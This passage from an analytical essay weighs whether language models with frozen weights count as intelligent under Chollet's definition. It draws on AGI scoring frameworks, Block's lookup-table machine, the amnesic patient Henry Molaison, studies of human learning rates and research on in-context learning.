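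The paper rated the leading language models of its day as "emerging" AGI, one level below "competent", and according to Todd its 2025 update still did. Those models were frozen when people used them, so a system can be rated on the scale without changing its weights. To reach "competent", a frozen model would presumably have to learn new skills about as well as an average skilled person, but the paper does not require it to learn them by updating its weights.

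Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, go much further and answer yes. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, they start from the common idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They accept that there is no sharp threshold. Unlike OpenAI's charter, they don't require autonomy, so an oracle that only answered questions, but answered them correctly, would count as intelligent.

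They also address the objection that children learn concepts from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of data. They reply that one system can learn more efficiently than another without being more intelligent. A chess master who took ten years to reach a given level, they write, is "just as good a chess player" as one who took a single year. That is true, but it is a point about skill. Chollet could agree that the two play equally well and still call the faster learner more intelligent, if both started with the same knowledge and the faster one needed less practice. The example will persuade only readers who already think that intelligence depends on the level of skill reached.

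In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Elisa Freschi objects that the comparison leaves out the size of the gap, since an infant learns a language from a tiny fraction of a model's data. She takes this to mean that the infant recognizes patterns while the model relies on the sheer volume of data. Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, objects to the starting definition. In principle, a big enough lookup table could handle any task that consists of typed questions and answers, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He concludes that how a system produces its answers matters. This is a serious objection to defining intelligence by performance, but it has little to do with freezing, because a table that gained new entries every night would be no more intelligent.

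The starting definition also has a problem. Learning an unfamiliar job over several months is a cognitive task that humans can do. If the definition includes this task, either frozen models must be able to do it too, or Chen and colleagues must treat it as one of the exceptions that "almost all" allows.

### Memory as a tenth of the score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, list the tasks explicitly. They count an AI as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. They take the abilities to test from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of data on how people's scores on different tests correlate. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 percentage points, and an AI must score 100% to count as AGI.

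| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

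Long-term memory storage is the ability to take in new information and keep it. Sample tasks include recalling a shopping list from an earlier conversation and formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. Adaptation within a task is part of on-the-spot reasoning and is worth one point. It is measured by the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must infer an unstated rule for sorting cards from being told whether each choice was right. GPT-5 scored zero on this. Induction, or finding the rule behind a set of examples, is worth four points, and GPT-5 got two. The abilities closest to Chollet's idea of intelligence therefore account for roughly five points in a hundred, compared with ten for long-term memory storage.

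A model with no lasting memory could therefore score 90 at most and would not be AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this case and say that a form of amnesia would severely limit the system.

It is less clear that a frozen model must score zero on storage. Hendrycks and colleagues call the reliance on huge context windows a "capability contortion", meaning the use of a strength to cover up a weakness. They consider it inefficient and say it breaks down when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. They regard searching an external database as a contortion too, and suggest that a real memory might be an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. However, their definition consists of tasks that anyone can grade, and a frozen model with well-kept notes might well produce the shopping list. A grader who looked only at the answer would give it the points, while one who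 took the remarks about contortions seriously might refuse. I think the first grader has the better case, because the description of the ability does not mention weights.

An August 2026 copy of Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gives scores for only these two models, so the zeros may not apply to newer ones. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) also uses their published scores. It classes memory storage, along with acquired knowledge, as crystallized rather than fluid intelligence.

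Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticizes the equal weights. He imagines a system that does very well on speed and remembers nothing. The system gets nine points for speed, but he doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, and they recommend publishing the whole profile because the total can mislead. Adding the ten scores doesn't fit the engine comparison very well. Multiplying them would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero, because one of its scores is zero.

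*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a different problem: a test validated on people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Someone who can recall last week's conversation has probably retained other things from that week, but a model that looks up the transcript may have retained nothing else.

### Fast learning without generality

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, want to drop AGI as a goal because they don't think even people are general. They argue that evolution made us good at what survival required, and that we overlook the rest. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, who is weak compared with an ordinary modern chess program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder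 and colleagues answer that with the time and memory people actually have, they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

In place of AGI they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also fill gaps in human ability. They measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. They reject universal intelligence because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. That is a good reason not to make a perfect score the goal of AI research, but a scale can still rank systems that will never reach the top. They also object that Chollet calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense", which they consider a contradiction. This objection concerns the word "general" and does not affect his idea of efficiency.

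A system that learns faster can be less efficient. Suppose one system learns to read a new kind of medical scan in an hour from a million examples, and another takes a week but needs only fifty. The first adapts faster, but if both started with the same knowledge, the second would score higher on Chollet's formula. Goldfeder and colleagues also want models with strong built-in assumptions about the world, because these make adaptation faster, whereas Chollet counts such assumptions as priors, which lower the score.

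Superhuman adaptable intelligence requires learning by definition, but it does not require the weights to change. A frozen model that improved from examples in its context would be adapting, perhaps within minutes. It would have more trouble covering the required range of skills, because some take people years to learn and might not fit in any context window. Goldfeder and colleagues also hope for systems that can transfer what they know to a new task without practice. A frozen model that did this would need no time to adapt, so it would score very highly on the measure for a task where it had learned nothing.

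### How the definitions compare

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* groups definitions of AGI by what each counts as an achievement, then applies them to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Performance-based definitions can support the claim if one accepts the choice of tasks. Economic definitions can't settle it without evidence that machines are broadly replacing workers. "Levels of AGI" rates the systems as "emerging", and neither Hendrycks and colleagues' profile nor Chollet's approach supports the claim. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a well-educated adult as the comparison, but their definition requires a system to match the adult on every ability, not just on many tasks.

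The framework has a single author, who chose the definitions and scored them himself. His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and includes a best score of 24 percent in the 2025 ARC competition, which newer systems have beaten. His conclusion that capability results alone can't settle the matter doesn't depend on those figures, because people would still disagree about what to count. The table below compares the definitions on whether they require learning, which none of his five scoring criteria covers.

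| Definition | What it measures | Is learning required? | Verdict on a frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | New skill relative to priors and experience | Yes, within each task | Has some intelligence if it gains skill during a task |
| *Universal Intelligence* | Reward in all computable environments, with simple ones counting most | Not in the formula, but a high score needs it | Eligible; a short context window lowers its score |
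| Wang | Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources | Yes | The network alone fails; with context and notes it is arguable |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Only if the work demands it | Can qualify |
| "Levels of AGI" | Performance and breadth compared with skilled people | As one ability among many | Has reached "emerging"; higher levels are open to it |
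| Chen and colleagues | Ability to do almost all human cognitive tasks | Efficient learning is not | Qualifies already |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Yes, for full marks | At most 90 percent without lasting memory; graders may differ on notes |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Speed of learning important tasks to a superhuman level | Yes | Qualifies only if it can learn all of them without changing its weights |

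## Hard cases for the definition

One way to choose between definitions of intelligence is to test them on cases where most people already have an opinion. Step 1 of the argument, which equates intelligence with efficiency at acquiring new skills, gives a plausible answer about Deep Blue. Its answers are less plausible for a system that can do nearly everything from the start, or for a person who loses the ability to learn halfway through a normal life.

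Chollet offered his definition as a tool for research, so a conflict with ordinary opinion would not refute it. Such a conflict would matter for the argument about frozen models, though, because most people will take "not intelligent" in its ordinary sense.

### A system that starts with every answer

A system that starts with the whole solution to a task scores zero on it, because its priors are 1 and its generalization difficulty is 0. Chollet accepts this, writing that a system that can do well from the start "would score poorly on our intelligence metric" because intelligence has to involve learning and adaptation.

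That seems right for a chess machine. But imagine a being that came into existence this morning with every skill any person has ever had. It can repair an engine, argue a case in court and comfort a child. The definition gives it a score of zero on all these tasks, because it didn't have to learn any of them. Most people who met it would probably call it the most intelligent being they had ever met. They might be astonished to hear that it had never learned anything, but still not change their minds.

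A being may have no need to learn something and still be able to learn. Suppose a freak accident produces an exact physical copy of a fifty-year-old engineer. If we measure each of them from the start of their existence, the engineer gets a positive score for algebra because she learned it at school, while her copy gets zero because it knew algebra from its first moment. But if both started learning Hungarian tomorrow, they would learn it equally fast. The copy's zero for algebra depends on when the measuring started and doesn't measure what its brain can do now.

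Chollet has a good reply, which is to test both on something neither knows. When he explains the definition informally, he speaks of tasks "not known in advance", and he wants tests to exclude any task that the system or its developers have seen. The engineer and her copy tie on Hungarian. The being with every human skill is harder to test, but people can always invent a new game. If it picks up new games as quickly as people do, it is intelligent by the definition. If it can't pick up any, it lacks an ability that people have, so it didn't have every human skill after all. This fits Chollet's view that skill at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is a "meta-task" that consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks. He also counts built-in assumptions about how to learn as part of intelligence rather than a head start to control for, though he admits that the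 line between these and ordinary knowledge is partly subjective.

Suppose a being has every existing skill but can't gain another. Working as a doctor, it sees a patient whose combination of symptoms appears in no textbook, and it reasons out the cause. In Chollet's formalism, a fixed skill program can include the ability to adapt to new situations within its task, so the diagnosis uses medical skill the being already has and doesn't count toward its intelligence. Yet most people would say this kind of reasoning is what they mean by intelligence.

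A defender of the definition could answer that diagnosing the strange patient is a small act of learning, because the doctor ends up able to recognize a disease it could not recognize before. This is fair, but the result then depends on how broadly one defines a task. The doctor used a skill it already had if the task is medicine, but acquired a skill from a single case if the task is identifying this disease. The formula takes the list of tasks as given, so it can't settle which description is right. Anyone who uses step 1 to deny that a system is intelligent therefore has to say how broad a task is and apply the same standard to people.

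### A machine that looks up its side of the conversation

Chollet used a lookup table for a video game to show that skill can come without generalization. Philosophers have a grander version. In 1981 Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, attacked the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. He imagined a machine that has this capacity for any conversation of up to an hour and works as follows:

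1. A huge team of programmers writes down every possible typed conversation of that length in which one party's remarks all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
2. They store all the conversations on tape.
3. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line.
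4. When the person answers, the machine keeps only the conversations that match everything typed so far, and again types out the next line of one of them.

Block concludes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He considers the objection that nobody could build it. Lowering a borrowed figure, he roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the view he is attacking is a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be logically possible to refute it.

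Chollet's formula also gives the machine a score near zero, because its priors for an hour's conversation are about as high as they can be. Suppose the person at the keyboard invents a card game, explains it and plays three rounds. Aunt Bertha would improve from round to round, so the programmers have written conversations in which she improves, and the machine types them out. It seems to be adapting within a task, but its tape held her progress at this game, and at every other game that anyone could explain in an hour, before the conversation began. The machine would pass a test that looked only for improvement, which supports Chollet's case for also considering what a system started with. Improvement at a newly invented game is much better evidence of adaptation in a machine that somebody could actually build, because no real memory could hold all those games.

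So how a system produces its behavior seems to matter, and the behavior alone can mislead, but it doesn't follow that the process has to be efficient learning. Block says his machine lacks "richness" of information processing. He adds that this perhaps has something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, and wishes he could say more. He also uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, which a machine could have without being a fast learner, whereas Chollet wants a scale on which one thinker can rank above another.

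A second machine could hold the same hour of conversation by working out each reply from what it knows about people and the world, and be as good as Aunt Bertha from the moment it is switched on. Chollet's formula scores both this machine and Block's tape machine at practically zero, because both started with the solution. Block's argument gives no reason to group the two, and if anything it distinguishes them, because the tape machine never works out a reply. Chollet and Block agree about the tape machine, but their different reasons lead to different answers about a machine that reasons well and has nothing to learn.

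Chollet and Block also differ over how much a machine's origin matters to whether it is intelligent. Chollet credits a chess program's performance to the people who wrote it. Block makes a similar point with a story about a man called Jones, who seems to play brilliantly against two grandmasters at once but is copying each one's moves against the other. But in a footnote Block adds that his conversation machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its own processing is so elementary. By that standard, a machine's history is only evidence about its intelligence, and a trained network could be intelligent even though people and data made it what it is.

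Some philosophers dispute even Block's main point. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to his paper, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. If that is right, the example doesn't support any definition based on process, including Chollet's. But Block stipulated that the machine would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed, which makes it hard to argue that its answers are at fault.

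### The prodigy and the plodder

Chollet's formula averages efficiency over a list of tasks, which keeps a machine that can learn only noughts and crosses from outranking a person. But a narrow learner can still outrank a broad one. Suppose the list has a hundred tasks of equal value. The narrow learner can learn only the ten card games on the list, with a ratio of difficulty to priors and experience of 0.9 on each. The broad learner can learn all hundred tasks, with a ratio of 0.05 on each. The narrow learner averages 0.09 and the broad learner 0.05, so the narrow learner counts as nearly twice as intelligent, although it cannot learn any of the other ninety tasks, such as cooking or reading a map.

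Chollet's rule of comparing only systems with similar scopes would stop us from drawing that conclusion. We could compare the prodigy and the plodder only at cards, where the prodigy wins by eighteen to one. That comparison is accurate, but it leaves out the other ninety tasks. Most people would say that the prodigy has a gift for cards and the plodder has the more general mind. Chollet's broader account is consistent with this, because he describes general intelligence as depending on the breadth of a system's scope as well as on its efficiency. But apart from the average, which favors the prodigy, he gives no way to weigh breadth against efficiency.

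A slow learner who ends up better at everything is a harder case for the definition. Quick reaches the level of a decent tradesman in any trade after a hundred hours and then never improves. Slow needs a thousand hours to reach that level, but keeps improving and masters every trade it takes up. Chollet says that comparing the highest skill two systems reach "does not constitute an intelligence comparison". The comparison has to use a level that both can reach, here the decent tradesman's, so it leaves out Slow's later mastery. If hours are a fair stand-in for information and the two began with the same knowledge, the definition makes Quick about ten times as intelligent as Slow.

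The alternative version of the formula, which uses the highest skill each system can reach, could reverse the ranking, but only if whoever sets the values gives mastery enough value to outweigh the extra experience. Ordinary opinion is also divided, since we call clever people quick but also admire someone who takes longer over a problem and understands it better.

Chollet's best defense is that he accounts for what Slow has, which he calls potential. He recommends asking separately about a system's scope, potential, priors and efficiency, and about the training that would bring out the most in it. Together, the answers would leave out nothing about Slow. But he calls only efficiency "intelligence", and that causes a problem for step 4 of the argument, the claim that only an intelligent system could match people across most work. An employer who wants excellent work cares about scope and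 potential. Slow learning is a drawback, but a modest one if the machine learns once and every copy inherits the result. So even someone who accepts step 1 as a definition has a reason to doubt that the work requires efficiency.

### Henry Molaison

The cases so far are invented, but some real people have lost much of their ability to learn and kept the rest of their minds. The best known is Henry Molaison, called H.M. in the scientific literature, who had had epileptic seizures since he was 10 and could no longer work. In September 1953, when he was 27, surgeons removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. The seizures became less disabling, but he could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, the case report that the surgeon William Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner published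 in 1957, describes an examination in April 1955. Molaison gave the date as March 1953 and denied that anyone had spoken to him, though he had been talking to another doctor just before he came into the room.

His IQ went up. The table shows his scores on the standard intelligence scale and the matching memory scale. The average score on each is about 100.

| Age at testing | IQ | Memory quotient |
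|---|---|---|
| 27, shortly before the operation | 104 | – |
| 29 | 112 | 67 |
| 36 | 118 | 64 |
| 44 | 116 | – |
| 71–72 | 112 | – |

The scores at 36 come from Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, and the last two from *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*. Milner and colleagues think Molaison's scores may have improved because he had fewer seizures after the operation. Before it, he sometimes had a dozen minor seizures in a two-hour test session. Another such patient, a doctor known as D.C., had a similar operation in 1954, after which he had an IQ of 122 and a memory quotient of 70. Although he had been there for six weeks, he said his surroundings were unfamiliar because he had arrived the night before.

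Molaison lost the ability to retain new facts and events. In 1955 he could not learn a single hard pair of words even with practice, though people normally learn such pairs in a few repetitions. After six months in a job mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard frames, he could not describe the work or the place.

He could still learn some things by practice. In a summary of a talk for the American scientific society AAAS (2013), Milner recalled that he learned to draw while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved at a normal rate, though on the last trial he did not remember ever having done it before. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) found that he kept a skill of this kind for a year, and that amnesic patients could transfer it to a new pattern as well as healthy people could. He could also learn some facts if he met them often enough. He drew an accurate floor plan of the bungalow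 where he had lived for eight years, all after the operation, and he knew that President Kennedy had been assassinated. Bayley and Squire (2002), in *Medial Temporal Lobe Amnesia*, describe another profoundly amnesic patient, E.P., and attribute such gradual learning of facts to a form of memory that does not involve conscious recollection.

Molaison could also adapt within a task, as the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test showed. The test's unstated rule switches between color, shape and number. At 36, he completed all six stages in 84 cards. He made unusually few errors from sticking to an old rule, and Milner and colleagues suggest that his amnesia helped, because he quickly forgot a method once it had stopped working. At the end he believed he had used the same rule throughout.

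One could object that IQ tests are a poor guide to how brain damage affects intelligence. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* reports no impairment of Molaison's general intelligence, but similar tests had also failed to detect the damage in K.M., a man who lost the front part of both frontal lobes. *Hebb and Cattell*, a history of the idea of fluid and crystallized intelligence, reports that K.M.'s IQ rose from 83 to 94 after his operation. His doctors, Donald Hebb and Wilder Penfield, concluded that the available tests were inadequate for such cases. They proposed looking instead at how patients learned in social situations, adapted to drastic change and organized their own affairs. Molaison would have done badly by this standard, which is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than an IQ score is.

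However, the two men also differed in card sorting, and that result doesn't depend on the IQ tests. K.M. kept sorting by rules that no longer worked, yet he made only one mistake when he had to pick out twelve faces he had seen 90 seconds earlier. Molaison sorted well but had great difficulty with the faces. On a harder visual test, Molaison had to find faces in jumbles of black and white patches that he had not seen before, or at least did not remember seeing. He got 40 out of 44, better than any of eight healthy men of about his age.

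Molaison's result under step 1 depends on which kind of learning the step requires. If intelligence required accumulation across tasks, he would have lost most of it in 1953, and none of the people who tested him thought he had. Chollet's formula as written is more favorable to him, and more accurate. It resets a learner before each task, so forgetting the card test afterwards doesn't lower his score. He would score about as well as other people on tasks short enough to hold in mind, and very badly on longer ones. For example, he learned mazes only when the sequence of turns fit into his immediate memory, and even then extremely slowly. By this measure his intelligence was largely intact but much smaller in scope, which is roughly what his doctors described.

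People often compare frozen models to patients like him. His case shows that a mind can remain intelligent after most lasting learning has stopped. It doesn't show that a mind could become intelligent without such learning, because he had learned normally for 27 years before he lost the ability.

### Whether clever people learn faster

Woodrow (1946), in *The Ability to Learn*, reviewed experiments that compared people's intelligence-test scores with how much they improved through practice. In his own experiments, students practiced a set of simple tasks for several weeks. Their gains had little or no relation to their test scores. Gains on one task also did little to predict gains on another, so he found no sign of a general ability to improve. He concluded that intelligence cannot be identified with the ability to learn. These findings are a hard case for the definition because, if intelligence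 were efficiency at acquiring skills, one might expect people with high test scores to improve fastest.

There are three reasons not to take this as a refutation of Chollet. A gain is the difference between two scores and contains the errors of both, which hides real correlations. People who start near the top have less room to improve. And getting faster at a simple, repetitive task requires little generalization, so his formula would give it little weight.

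A more basic problem with all studies of this kind is that correlations between people can only pick up what varies between people. Nearly all runners have two legs, so the number of legs doesn't predict who wins a race, even though running depends on legs. Similarly, the ability to learn might separate every healthy person from Deep Blue without explaining why one student outscores another.

Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2009) used a harder kind of learning in *Associative Learning Predicts Intelligence Above and Beyond Working Memory and Processing Speed*. They gave 169 adolescents tasks in learning which items belong together, along with tests of reasoning, working memory and mental speed. They used the reasoning tests to estimate *g*, the general factor psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Learning predicted *g* even after they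 controlled for working memory and speed, which also each predicted *g* independently.

That result is evidence against Woodrow's sweeping conclusion, since some learning does go with intelligence. It is also evidence against equating intelligence with learning, because learning was only one of three contributors. The result fits the view of Gurevich, who doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. The result shows less about machines, because abilities that go together in adolescents need not go together in a machine, which may have a large working memory and high speed and yet learn poorly.

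The largest of these studies found that students hardly differ in how fast they learn. In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) analyzed 1.3 million observations from 27 datasets on students using online practice systems, in courses from elementary school to college. They estimated each student's initial accuracy and how much it improved with each opportunity to practice a skill. Although the students had usually had lectures or readings beforehand, those in the lower half began at about 55 percent correct and those in the upper half at about 75 percent. Their rates of improvement were very similar, at about 2.5 percentage points per opportunity.

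Each opportunity added about 0.1 to the log-odds of a correct answer. At that rate, a student who starts at 55 percent needs about twelve opportunities to reach 80 percent, and one who starts at 75 percent needs about three. A teacher who saw only how many opportunities each student needed would conclude that the second learns four times as fast, when the difference was in what they knew beforehand. This is good support for Chollet's insistence on controlling for priors.

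If students learn at nearly equal rates, the definition is harder to defend as an account of how people differ, because either people are nearly equal in intelligence or something else explains the differences that tests find. But these students were practicing well-defined skills and received instruction after their mistakes, so they had less to work out for themselves than they would with an unfamiliar puzzle. They may also have differed in how much they learned from the lectures, which the study would count as a difference in starting point rather than in learning. The regularity also doesn't extend to machines. OpenAI Five needed far more practice at Dota 2 than any person could fit into a lifetime, so efficiency can vary enormously among artificial learners, and the definition can still distinguish between them.

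## Whether a model with frozen weights can acquire a skill

Step 2 of the argument is that a frozen model acquires no new skills. Chollet came close to claiming this in a 2024 interview with Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He said that most of the time an LLM does only "static inference", answering prompts without learning anything on the fly. He described LLMs as banks of small stored programs, from which a model fetches a suitable one and applies it to each request. Intelligence, he said, requires writing a new program on the spot from pieces of old ones.

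His example was the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by shifting every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. He said that LLMs could do this for shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at a shift of nine. A system that had worked out the general method would handle any shift equally well.

Patel answered with the example of Google's Gemini 1.5. Google put a grammar book and a dictionary in the model's context for a language that has fewer than 200 living speakers and was not in its training data, and the model could then translate into that language. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its vast training data and reused it. He may be right, but one could explain any success this way unless someone specifies beforehand what counts as a template. Even if the model reused a general template for using grammar books, the books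 let it translate into a language that it otherwise could not. That is a new skill in the ordinary sense, though it may have required little that was new.

Chollet also said of the model that "its state is not adapting to the task at hand". Taken literally, this is false. The weights stay fixed, but the network also computes activations, which are the numbers that pass between its units as it processes a text. These depend on everything in the context, so they are different after three rounds of a game than before the first. Chollet may have meant that the activations change too little to amount to a new program. He did agree with Patel that LLMs cover the earliest part of a spectrum of generalization. In remarks quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he later speculated that OpenAI's o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning while it works on a problem. So his complaint seems to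 be more about how people used most models in 2024 than about fixed weights.

### Where the learner begins and ends

Applying Chollet's formalism to an LLM requires deciding what counts as the intelligent system and what counts as the skill program. Suppose a person explains a newly invented card game to a frozen model and plays three rounds with it, and the model plays the third round better than the first. Whether the model has acquired a skill depends on what counts as part of the learner.

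One option is to treat the developer's training process as the intelligent system and the finished model as the skill program it wrote. This is close to Chollet's example of an algorithm that trains networks to play games. He calls a skill program a "frozen version" of a system's abilities at a task, but the program may still adapt within that task, so the model's progress at the card game would count as part of its skill. The model would have no intelligence, because in the formalism only the system that writes skill programs can be intelligent. But no experiment could change this conclusion, since the model would still be a skill program even if it mastered the game after one hand.

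This boundary also fits LLMs poorly. The network in Chollet's example plays one game, while an LLM handles requests its developers never listed. Its task would have to be something like responding to whatever anyone types. If a task can be that broad, an adult's whole working life could also count as a single task, and everything the adult learned on the job as adaptation within it.

The second option is to treat the weights together with the growing context as the intelligent system. Chollet's formalism allows for this more easily than one might expect. Only the state of his intelligent system changes during training. The functions that update the state and write skill programs stay the same, so every learner in the formalism has a fixed part. For the card game, the pieces would correspond as follows:

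1. The context, with the rules and the record of play so far, is the state.
2. Adding the latest move and its result to the context is the update.
3. The weights, applied to the context as it stands, are a program for responding to the next situation.
4. If we stop adding to the context after the third round, the weights and that fixed record form a final skill program, which we can test on new hands.

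On this reading, fixed weights are no more an obstacle to learning than the fixed code of an ordinary training algorithm. An experiment can test whether the model acquired a skill by measuring how much better it plays with the record than without it.

The widest boundary also includes the model's notes and tools. The model might write down what it worked out about the card game, and the harness might put the note into its context the next day. The skill could then outlast the conversation, and the system could learn tasks too long for one context window. *Learning on the Job* is about systems of this kind, agents that learn from feedback in deployment. One can test whether the notes help by giving the same agent a series of related tasks twice, once keeping its notes and once wiping them after every task. If it does equally well both times, it has accumulated nothing useful.

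With the widest boundary, a tester also has to count anything an engineer wrote into the harness, such as advice on card games, among the system's priors. Any skill also belongs to the whole system, and replacing the database might remove it. Similarly, we say that a lawyer with her files can handle a case, but we take the files away to test her memory.

The boundary at the weights and context seems the fairest for step 2, because a file of weights does nothing on its own, and the thing people call intelligent or unintelligent is a model running on some text. Keeping to one boundary matters most. Someone who counts only the training process as a learner in step 2 can't conclude in step 5 that no frozen model will match people at most work, because the systems doing that work will have contexts, and probably notes and tools as well.

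### How fixed weights can carry out a learning procedure

Legg and Hutter's coin-guessing agent improved even though its rule never changed. A network's weights could also contain a learning rule, and training might be able to put one there.

This idea predates LLMs. *RL$^2$* (2016) applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the method uses a recurrent network, which carries some of its activations forward from one moment to the next. The network attempts the same problem, such as a maze, several times in a row, and its weights change only after the last attempt. Until then, it can improve only through those activations. Training maximizes the total reward over all attempts, so it favors networks that explore early and later use what they found. The activations adapt to the current problem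 faster than the weights, which learn slowly over many problems.

*When Context Sticks* (2026) describes language models in similar terms. Training is an outer loop that adjusts the weights over many tasks. During use, the model runs an inner loop, adapting to one task from the examples in its prompt. Researchers began to call this adaptation in-context learning in 2020, after finding that GPT-3 could often do a new task from a few examples.

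In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) tested the idea under controlled conditions. They used a transformer, the kind of network behind current LLMs, but theirs was small and had never been trained on text. Its task was like working out prices from bills. Each shop sells 20 goods at its own fixed but hidden prices. The network sees a series of purchases from one shop, each with the quantity of every good and the total, and must predict the total for a new purchase. (In the experiment, the quantities and prices were random numbers, which could be negative.) The researchers trained the network on 32 million shops, froze its weights and tested it on new shops.

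Twenty bills are just enough to work out 20 prices, and least squares, the standard statistical method, does so exactly. On a scale where always guessing zero gives an error of 1, the network's error was 0.02 after 20 bills and 0.0006 after 40. Garg and colleagues checked whether it could have done this by reusing the prices of a similar shop from training. Even the closest of the 32 million training shops would have given an error of about 0.2. They also trained a network on only 10,000 shops, and it did nearly as well, although the closest match would have given an error of about 0.5. So the network must have contained a procedure for working out prices. It was also fairly accurate under conditions that were absent from its training, such as random errors in the totals.

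von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, suggested what the procedure might be. Gradient descent is the usual way to train a network. It starts with a guess, measures the errors on the examples and changes the guess a little in the direction that reduces them. A transformer also has attention layers, in which each item in the context contributes to the prediction according to how well it matches the item the network is working on. With a simplified kind of attention, one layer can do exactly what one step of gradient descent does.

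A shop with a single product shows how. Let x be the quantity on a bill and y the total. Starting from a guessed price of zero, one step of gradient descent on N bills leads to this prediction for a new quantity:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i y_i \,(x_i \, x_{\text{new}})$$

Here η is the step size. Each earlier bill contributes its total, multiplied by its quantity and by the new quantity. The simplified attention layer computes the same thing. If the weights fix η/N at 0.2, and the bills show one unit for 3 and two units for 6, the layer computes the price of four units as 0.2 × (3 × 1 × 4 + 6 × 2 × 4), which is 12, the right answer. With the same weights, it also gives the right answer for a shop with a different unit price. If one unit costs 5 and two cost 10, it computes 0.2 × (5 × 1 × 4 + 10 × 2 × 4), which is 20.

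The quantities in this example suit the step size. If the bills had been for one unit and three units at a price of 3, the layer would have output 24 instead of 12. Training can find a step size that works well on average, and further layers can correct the error left by one step. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained single layers without prescribing their weights, and these behaved almost exactly like one step of gradient descent. But the researchers simplified the attention, used only numerical problems of this kind, and expected their account to explain only a limited part of what full transformers do.

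These experiments show that a network can learn without changing its weights. They don't yet give a frozen model a positive score on Chollet's formula, which counts only tasks that demand generalization. The shortest program that gets the totals of all 40 example bills right probably stores the 20 prices, because 20 prices take less space than 40 totals. That program also gets every future bill right, so the generalization difficulty is practically zero. A counterexample to step 3 needs a task where the simplest fit to the examples isn't good enough for new cases.

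### A change of weights that never happens

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) makes the difference between changing the context and changing the weights look even smaller. In a transformer, an attention layer passes its output to a small ordinary network with its own weights. The paper proves that the output stays exactly the same if part of the context is removed and those weights are changed in a particular way.

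With single numbers in place of long lists, the arithmetic is simple. Say the small network multiplies its input by 2, and the attention layer passes it 3 without the context and 4.5 with it. With the context the result is 9. Without the context, the result is also 9 if the weight is 3 instead of 2. The context has had the same effect as adding 1 to the weight. For whole layers, the smallest change that works is

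$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\,\delta A)\,A^{T}}{\lVert A \rVert^{2}}$$

where W is the weights, A is the attention layer's output without the context and δA is what the context adds to that output. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the design of Google's Gemma models.

Dherin and colleagues stress that the hardware never computes this change. The change also differs for every word the model processes, so there is no single new set of weights to save. The equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, even the random weights of an untrained network, so it alone can't show that a model is learning anything. Their better evidence comes from experiments on fitting linear functions, in which they compared the implied changes with real fine-tuning.

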